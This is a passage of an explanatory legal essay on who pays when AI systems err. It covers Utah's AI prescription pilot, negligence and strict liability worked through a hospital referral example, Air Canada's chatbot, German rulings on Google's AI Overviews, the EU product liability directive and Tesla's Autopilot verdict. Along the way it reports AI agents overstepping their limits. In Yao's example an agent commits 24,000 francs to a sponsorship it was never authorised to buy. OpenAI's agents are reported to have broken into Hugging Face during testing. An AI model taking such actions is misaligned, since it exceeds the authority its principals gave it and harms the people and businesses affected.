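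By the rule of three, if the physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, the rate of such errors is probably below 3 per cent. If they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6 per cent. These limits assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice half, the limits double to 6 and 1.2 per cent. A limit of 1.2 per cent may be acceptable for acne cream, where mistakes seldom do lasting damage, but 500 cases would be weak evidence for a heart drug.

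Utah's first such pilot does include drugs for chronic illness. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions, at $4 each according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Physicians check all the early renewals and about 10 per cent of later ones. The full checks were originally to end after 250 renewals in total, across about 190 drugs. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

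If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, 10,000 renewals will contain about ten such errors, and a random 10 per cent sample has a 35 per cent chance of missing them all. The state also requires companies to reach a set rate of agreement with the reviewing physicians before moving to lighter checks. Automation bias could inflate that rate, because a physician who approves a wrong renewal without much thought counts as agreeing.

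In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. The board also urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot already included many added safeguards. Hooper Lundy writes that the incidents reported by then ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk.

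### Who is liable once review ends

Every AI prescription in Utah carries the name of a licensed physician, even if no physician has looked at it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the named physician as an accountable practitioner behind every order, and tells patients that the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed.

The signed contract with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), gives the physician more protection. The state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on keeping medical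 records and making them available to patients, so a patient may have less evidence to bring to court.

Patients keep the right to sue both the physician and the company, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. A claim against the physician would raise the unsettled question of what standard of care applies to physicians who lend their names to prescriptions they never see. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says that courts have not worked out liability for such systems, mostly because they have not been asked to. A claim against the company looks more promising because the company chose the system, runs it, and is fully responsible under the agreement for monitoring it.

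Before enrolling any patients, each company must either buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure itself, which means paying claims from its own funds. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. A patient whose prescription came from a company that insures itself can collect only if the company still has the money.

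## Liability for fault and for a company's own AI

An injured person who wants to sue the company behind a system, rather than the doctor who signed for it, ordinarily has two options. They can show that the developer or deployer was careless, or persuade a court that what the system said or did counts as the company's own statement or act.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

Suppose a hospital's AI system puts an urgent patient in the routine queue. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the hospital owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law awards money for that kind of injury.

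A hospital owes its patients a duty. The developer has no contract with them, but British and American courts have long held that a manufacturer owes a duty to people whom its product could foreseeably injure. The duty is narrower when the only loss is money. American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for such losses, so a developer is better protected when its software gives bad tax advice than when it delays a cancer diagnosis.

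Causation depends on what would have happened without the fault. If a hospital carelessly left out a check that would not have caught a patient's case, the patient recovers no damages. It can be hard to prove which cases a check would have caught.

### How much checking is reasonable

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, B should be compared with the reduction in P × L.

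The hospital's 100 misses a year cause $50 of expected harm per referral. Suppose a check costing $20 per referral would catch half of the misses. It would prevent $25 of expected harm per referral, so a hospital that leaves it out is negligent. Suppose a further check, costing $40 per referral, would catch only the other half. It would also prevent $25, which is less than it costs, so the hospital may leave it out. Over a year, the first check costs $2 million and prevents $2.5 million in losses, while the second costs $4 million and also prevents $2.5 million.

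A careful hospital therefore runs the first check, but 50 urgent patients a year still wait in the wrong queue. Their losses total $2.5 million, and they cannot recover any of it under negligence law because the hospital took every precaution the law required.

The hospital has to assess each check separately. Together they cost $60 and prevent $50 of harm, so a hospital that considered them only as a package might wrongly conclude that it needed neither. The second check becomes compulsory if the average loss from a miss rises from $50,000 to more than $80,000, or if the check's cost falls below $25. At $60 an hour, a nurse who spent a minute on each referral and caught 40 misses would cost about $1 and prevent $20 of harm per referral. On those figures, a hospital that let the system sort referrals with nobody reading them would be negligent by a wide margin.

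Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and some jurors would be angry to learn that a hospital had weighed a patient's health against $40. The calculation also requires the system's error rate. A hospital that has measured it can use it to defend the checks it chose, but a patient's lawyer can use the same figure to show that the hospital should have done more.

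### What counts as a careful machine

Deciding whether the system's own choice was reasonable is harder, because software cannot be careless in the way a tired nurse can. One approach, which Choi prefers, is to ignore the choice and examine how the developers built the system. Even when nobody can explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, its developers can usually explain how they chose the data, trained the network and tested it.

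Another approach is to compare the system with a competent human. Choi cites one proposal to judge an AI's act as if a person had done it, and another to exempt a self-driving car from liability if it is at least twice as safe as human drivers. The two proposals can lead to very different results. Suppose the hospital's staff, sorting by hand, would miss 200 urgent cases a year, while the system misses 100, of which a competent nurse would have caught 30. Those 30 patients would have a claim if each case were judged separately, but no patient would have one if the system were judged by its average, because it misses half as many cases as the staff would.

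The case-by-case test would cost the hospital $1.5 million a year. That need not discourage the hospital from using the system, because it would also have to pay for its staff's careless misses, which might cost more. The test would also compensate the patients with the most understandable grievance, those whose referrals any competent nurse would have marked urgent.

Yiheng Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes looking for particular safeguards instead. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard", the developer of an AI agent has taken reasonable care if the agent:

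- asks for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, affects outsiders, or has serious financial or legal consequences
- shows its sources and how uncertain it is
- checks during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wanted
- keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. In Yao's view, a request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, so a developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without asking may be liable. The man would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend.

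The proposal's main attraction is that a judge can find out whether a confirmation screen existed without understanding neural networks. But it works better for an agent that occasionally does something drastic than for a system whose every decision is serious. Each referral affects a patient, so under the first requirement someone would have to confirm 100,000 decisions a year, with all the weaknesses of human sign-off. A system with all four safeguards could still put an urgent patient in the routine queue.

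### Whether AI builders should count as professionals

Courts could also judge AI builders by the customs of their field, as they traditionally judge doctors. Choi has doubts about this, partly because training a neural network differs from ordinary programming. Programmers write each line of a conventional program for a purpose, and the result can become too complex for experts to understand. Someone training a network makes fewer choices, and the error rate is easier to measure. They pick a structure and a learning method, adjust some settings and prepare the data before the training runs without them. Choi therefore thinks experts may come to agree on standards for much of this work, in which case juries could apply the ordinary test of reasonable care.

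Choi's other reason is that society did not yet depend on AI in 2024, so AI builders had a weaker claim to the deference that protects essential services. Choi would hold AI builders strictly liable for now, as the first *Restatement* did with early aviation. Later, courts could apply malpractice rules to matters of judgement and ordinary negligence to the rest. The period of strict liability may be short, since AI is already renewing prescriptions in Utah.

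Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes making AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products and have to follow binding technical and ethical standards, and they could lose their livelihood for falling below them. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools developed early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some of which were built, tested and put into use within four weeks. A review of 62 models that diagnosed Covid-19 or predicted its course from chest scans found none fit for clinical use. Sharma reads Choi as objecting that the field is too young to have agreed standards, and replies that a profession is needed to create them.

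Reviewers found basic errors in so many of the pandemic tools that, under this plan, a court deferring to custom might have accepted such errors. The profession would therefore have to write better standards before courts deferred to it. Licensing would also have to be compulsory, as Sharma intends, since hardly any software engineers took the American licensing exam. Sharma hopes licensing would give engineers more control over how their employers design AI.

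### Whether ordinary negligence law can cope

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers it an exaggeration to say that AI is too unpredictable for negligence law. Some legal scholars hold that view because they think nobody can be careless about a harm they could not foresee. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medicine, where it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch would adjust the existing rules for very complex or opaque systems, and for systems whose benefits go largely to people other than the company that pays for accidents. A company that had to pay for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might offer too little of a useful service.

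Herbosch is probably right about foreseeability. The developer of the referral system can easily foresee that it will misread some letters, though not which ones. Yao accepts that courts can treat such failures as foreseeable in general, but adds that this does not settle how to divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a user.

Whether negligence law works well also depends on its purpose. Herbosch looks for the rules that bring society the greatest overall benefit. By that measure the hospital's result is a success, because the hospital runs the check that is worth its cost and skips the one that isn't. Someone who thinks the law should compensate people for a machine's mistakes would call the same result a failure, because 50 patients receive no compensation.

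### A chatbot that misdescribed a fare

The second route starts with deciding whose words or acts the system's output counts as. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. According to the airline's chatbot, passengers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the actual rule, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

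In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also reasoned that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded about C$812, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

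The tribunal decided *Moffatt* in negligence, although people usually cite the case for the rule that a company is responsible for its chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so a company with good test records might do better. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

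Schneier, a security expert, thinks the law should treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for what its human writers publish and bound by contracts that its human agents sign. If it could disown the mistakes of an AI doing the same jobs, it would have a reason to replace its employees with AI even where the AI did the work worse.

### Google's AI Overviews in the German courts

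A court in Munich ordered Google to stop publishing false statements without having to find that Google had been careless. In January 2026, someone searched for Verlagshaus24, a German publishing house's online shop, together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary that responds to a search, began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered complaints and frequent name changes. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

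The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publisher used Google's online form. On 10 February, a search still produced similar text.

German courts had mostly required search engines to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court LG München I (2026) refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews. The summary at issue used its own wording and structure, and it made accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publisher that brought the case therefore could not sue the owners of those pages, and it might have had nobody to sue if it could not sue Google. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that being able to check a false statement does not excuse whoever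 made it, and that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The court threatened Google with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition but awarded no damages. A German court can order someone to stop without finding fault, but damages usually require fault, so the publisher might still have to prove carelessness to recover lost sales. Two of the publisher's complaints also failed. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, one was about a statement that neither summary contained. Security Management reported that Google would appeal and had called the decision "not yet final".

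Other German courts are divided. On 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, explains that the court did not treat such summaries as the search engine's own advertising because users understand them as drawn from other websites. Grünecker finds this closer to how AI search works in practice. The Munich and Berlin decisions applied different laws, and both could be right, since a reader may know that a summary draws on other websites and still believe a false accusation in it.

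Google lost a later case in Aachen, described in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), after its AI Mode confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed the other man's criminal conviction to him. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, but Google declined to act, and the court then prohibited the false answers. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability. But one of the paper's examples, a Frankfurt decision, accepted liability only in principle, and the claim failed because the summary was not false. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter, since a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

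A great deal depends on the outcome. Schneier estimates that there are 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high if many searches produce no summary, and most errors harm nobody. But at that rate, even if only one error in a million damaged someone's reputation, there would be about 500,000 such cases a year.

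### Workday and the employers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court has considered attributing a system's decisions to its developer. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down, once in the middle of the night, within an hour of his applying.

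American discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, and if that was true, it did not matter that software did the rejecting. Under Mobley's remaining claims, Workday can be liable if its screening method disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if he does not prove carelessness or intent.

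In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

### A chatbot that promised to pay

A Chinese court refused to hold a company to its chatbot's promise. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

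The court dismissed the claim in a ruling that Chinese media reported in January 2026. It held that an AI has no legal personality and cannot form an intention to be bound, and that the company had not adopted the promise as its own. It treated the chatbot as a service and asked whether the company had been at fault, rather than applying strict liability. The court found no fault because the company had warned users that answers could be wrong and had used common methods of improving accuracy. It also found that the user had not shown that the wrong answer caused any loss.

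Although the result looks like the opposite of *Moffatt*, a court could reach both by asking whether a reasonable person would have understood the statement as coming from the company. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares on the airline's own website, and Moffatt lost money by believing it. The Hangzhou user was using a general-purpose chatbot that offered a large reward for catching it in a mistake, and few people would take that offer as a considered promise by the company. The customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to a price of $1 would probably fail the same test.

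### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. Yao points out that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

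If the invented hospital were in California, it could not defeat a claim by arguing that no human had put the patient in the routine queue. It could still show that it ran the $20 check and that the $40 check would have cost more than the harm it prevented. It might also blame the developer for training the system badly, and the developer might reply that the hospital's patients were unlike those in its tests. Patients would have to prove that one of the two was careless. If the developer had also taken every precaution worth its cost, the 50 patients whose cases the $20 check missed would lose their claims.

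## Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the 50 patients whose cases the first check missed, no matter how careful the developer had been. That would cost it $2.5 million a year, or $25 per referral.

People who favour this rule point out that the developer knew its product would fail some patients and earned money from every referral. The developer can recover the $25 through its price, while a single patient has to absorb a $50,000 loss. The rule also spares courts from deciding how a careful company would have trained a neural network. Opponents reply that a company that did everything reasonable doesn't deserve to pay, and that patients can insure themselves against such losses, as many already do against illness.

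### How strict liability affects care and use

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the standard comparison by the legal economist Steven Shavell, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver, for instance, can drive more slowly or make fewer trips.

If courts work perfectly and every injured person claims, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. Suppose the developer builds the two checks from the Hand formula example into its product, and pays for them and for every remaining miss.

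| Checks used | Cost of checks per referral | Compensation per referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| First only | $20 | $25 | $45 |
| Both | $60 | $0 | $60 |

The developer chooses only the first check, as it would under negligence law. Having to pay for the other 50 misses does not lead it to add the second.

Strict liability can lead a developer to take more care than a negligence rule would when courts don't know which precautions were available. Better training data might cost $3 per referral and prevent ten of the remaining misses, a benefit worth $5 per referral. A patient's lawyer may never learn that this was possible, and a court would then not find the developer negligent for ignoring it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every miss, so it has a reason to look for such improvements itself.

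The two rules differ more in how widely people use the product. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays nothing for the $25 of harm, so its price doesn't include it. A specialist clinic whose senior doctors read every referral letter and miss almost nothing would then buy the system to save $10 per referral in staff time, while its patients lost $25 per referral. If the price included the $25, the clinic would keep using its doctors instead.

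Shavell found that liability matters less when customers understand a product's risks, because they treat the expected loss as part of the price. The hospital could estimate that loss by studying the developer's test results. But patients are the ones who wait in the wrong queue, and they seldom choose their hospital's software.

The calculation changes if most injured patients never claim. If only one in ten claimed, the developer would pay $5 per referral with no checks and $22.50 with the first check, so it would skip the check. Negligence law has the same weakness. Strict liability should encourage some people to claim because they no longer have to prove carelessness, but they still have to discover that the system made an error.

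### When it deters a useful product

Strict liability can also keep a good product out of use if the alternative is subject to a more lenient rule. Suppose sorting by hand would cost the hospital $40 per referral in wages and miss 200 urgent cases a year, while the system with the first check costs $30 per referral and misses 50. Including the harm to patients, sorting by hand costs $140 per referral and the system costs $55.

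If the developer has to pay for every miss, the system's price rises to $55 per referral. The hospital pays nothing for mistakes its staff make despite due care, so if all 200 of their misses are of that kind, sorting by hand still costs it only $40. The hospital goes back to sorting by hand to save $15 per referral, and 150 more urgent patients a year wait in the routine queue.

A legislature could avoid this by making hospitals pay for careful human mistakes too, but that would overturn the principle that doctors owe patients due care but don't guarantee a cure. It could instead charge the developer only for misses beyond the number staff would have made. The system in this example makes no extra misses, so the 50 patients would again receive nothing. The problem also disappears if the system is sufficiently cheaper than sorting by hand. If sorting by hand cost $60, the hospital would buy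 the system even with the $25 added.

### What the EU treats as a defective product

European countries have had strict liability for defective products since a 1985 directive, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question by covering software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or access it over the internet. It treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

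EU product liability law does not treat information as a product, which could matter for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper, holding that the paper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, courts would have to decide whether the claim concerned the software or the information it produced. The referral system is an easier case because it puts patients in a queue rather than giving them advice.

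The injured person does not have to show carelessness but must show a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compensation is therefore harder to get under the directive than under the rule in the $2.5 million example. After the first check, the system misses a quarter as many urgent cases as the hospital's staff would, so the developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect more safety than that.

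When a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A patient could reasonably argue that this applies to a system that sorts referrals by urgency, since much of the reason for sorting them is to prevent harmful delays. But such a failure is one factor among several, and it is uncertain whether courts would treat each missed urgent referral as a defect or judge the system by its overall record.

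Publishing a system's error rate would not rule out a finding that it is defective, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. For products with especially high risks, a court may find an item defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treated all copies of a software version as one series, a single judgment could help everyone harmed by the same error.

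### Who can be sued, and for how long

A patient can sue the company that developed the system or the one that put its name on it. If the system runs on another company's language model and a defect in that model caused the harm, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. If nobody can identify such a company in the EU, the patient can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor is liable only if it fails to do so within a month.

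A hospital that only uses the system is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it remains an ordinary negligence claim. That could change if the hospital retrained the system without the developer's involvement, because anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Neither a contract nor national law may cap or exclude what the injured person can recover under the directive.

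Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Software developers cannot use this defence while they control the software, and being able to send updates counts as control. They can therefore be liable for a faulty update, for failing to supply a necessary safety update, or for harmful behaviour that the system learned in use. Claims usually expire ten years after the product reaches the market, but a substantial change, including one caused by the system's own learning, starts a new ten-year period.

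A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. A developer that measured one miss per 1,000 referrals before selling the system could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered its tendency to miss cases. This defence might succeed for a weakness that no one yet knew how to test for. Countries have some freedom to exclude the defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do so while Germany will mostly keep it.

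### What the injured person has to prove

The patient must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. Once the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence in a form people can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records.

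Courts must presume that a product is defective in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A missing log that the law requires can count.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

If the patient has established a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

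The most useful rule for AI applies when the technology makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove. The patient then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. The manufacturer may contest the difficulty and rebut every presumption. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's requirement of uniform rules.

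If a patient's cancer grew while the referral sat in the routine queue, these rules would help show what the system did with the referral letter. The patient might still face a medical dispute about whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

### Harms the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Individuals cannot claim for property used only for work or for data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

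These limits exclude many of the best-known disputes about AI. Jake Moffatt lost money on an air fare, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination, and the Munich publisher is a company complaining of harm to its reputation. None of them could have used this directive, although it does not affect other claims under national law.

### Which countries are ready

The new rules apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Each of the 27 member states has to write the rules into its own law by that date. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, and another twelve had draft laws. Covington (2025), another law firm, listed the same three countries in its update of 17 August 2026.

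Germany has since become at least the fourth country to adopt the directive into national law. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In Austria, the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

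### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept the fault requirement, but it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and made it easier to show that a company's carelessness led to what its system did.

Suppose an employer ignored its legal duties when using a hiring system, and the system rejected an applicant. Under the proposal, if the breach had probably influenced the rejection, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the employer proved otherwise. The applicant would still have had to show that the rejection caused a loss. The proposal covered deployers as well as developers, and could have supported claims for discrimination or financial loss where national law allowed them. It would not have helped the hospital's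 50 patients, since nobody had been careless.

Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should answer for harm as the charger's maker does. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced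 AI?*

The charger example gives weak support to van Sparrentak's request for a law that covers testing and development, because the new product liability directive already covers consumers injured by a defective AI product. But the request does address a real gap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, the victim was a business rather than a consumer, and the directive exempts developers that have not yet marketed a product or put it into service.

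Kokalari overlooks the fact that the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. A better reason to wait is that no court has yet applied the new product rules, so nobody knows how many victims they will not cover. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

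### Benavides v. Tesla

American product liability is mostly state law, and it is often less strict than its name implies. A company is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, where an item leaves the factory different from its design. For a design defect, many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which brings back much of the Hand formula. The 50 patients would probably fail that test, because the only alternative design in the example adds the $40 check.

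In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to apply product liability to a car that was partly driving itself. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. While he reached down for a phone he had dropped, the car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

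Tesla blamed McGee, who accepted that he was at fault and that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and oversold what the system could do.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It assessed the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

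The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver was obviously careless. But under Florida law each party pays only its own share of the losses, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's two thirds. Under the EU directive, the fault of a third party such as McGee does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, so Tesla would have been liable for all of the victims' losses. However, European courts usually value such losses at far less, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

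American courts are less settled about software that is not part of a car. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages. European law draws a similar distinction between software and information.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

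Some activities in the United States carry strict liability without proof of a defect. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage no matter how careful it was, because flying debris remains a serious danger even when everyone takes care. Under the current *Restatement*, the activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm that reasonable care cannot remove, and it must not be in common use.

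Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI meets the first requirement because AI models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and no safeguard stops them every time. Porcaro would let victims claim from both the company hosting a model and whoever was using or testing it, but concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or lost money. The requirement that the activity be uncommon may be even harder to meet, because so many ordinary offices now use AI.

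Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Under an older version of the *Restatement*, courts were supposed to weigh an activity's value to the community against its dangers, which supports Calo's prediction. Without strict liability, injured people would have to prove negligence. Calo thinks negligence liability could still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

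### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature could impose strict liability without waiting for the courts. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published in July, is a draft that lawmakers can adopt. It would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful general-purpose models, caused any of the following in one event or over 12 months:

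- at least 100 deaths
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own. Deployers and users would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions.

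The Institute compares frontier AI to explosives and toxic chemicals, and argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Limiting the bill to catastrophes spares small companies and most everyday uses, but the limit is arbitrary, because the families of 100 people killed by a model would not have to prove fault or a defect, while the family of a single victim would.

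The 12-month rule might also cover harms that are not "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense. Suppose 100 hospitals sort referrals with the same frontier model, each has 50 misses a year, and one miss in ten causes a serious injury, for a total of 500 serious injuries a year. Read literally, the bill would make the model's developer strictly liable for these ordinary sorting errors, although a single hospital's errors would fall far below the threshold.

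A more basic difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell showed in 1986 that this weakens the incentive to take care, because a developer with $10 billion would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Compulsory insurance could help, but only up to the amount insurers would cover.

### Bills that would limit liability

Other proposals would protect developers. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill, the RISE Act, covering AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. Developers would be immune from many lawsuits over the AI's errors if they published specified information about how the model works and had not been reckless. In those cases, patients would have to sue the doctor instead.

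In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill defined disaster in nearly the same way as the Future of Life Institute would three months later, but used the definition to opposite effect. A frontier developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for $1 billion of property damage, if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore protect a merely careless developer from a claim it could lose under ordinary negligence law. OpenAI argued that this approach would reduce serious risks and help avoid conflicting state rules.

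OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested his own liability framework, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A law limited to those companies might have helped Hugging Face, but it would leave most patients harmed by a hospital's software with the claims they already have.

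## Proving that the system was wrong

Even under strict liability, an injured patient has to prove that the system made a mistake and that the mistake caused harm. Someone whose cancer grew while a referral letter sat in the hospital's routine queue would need to establish five things:

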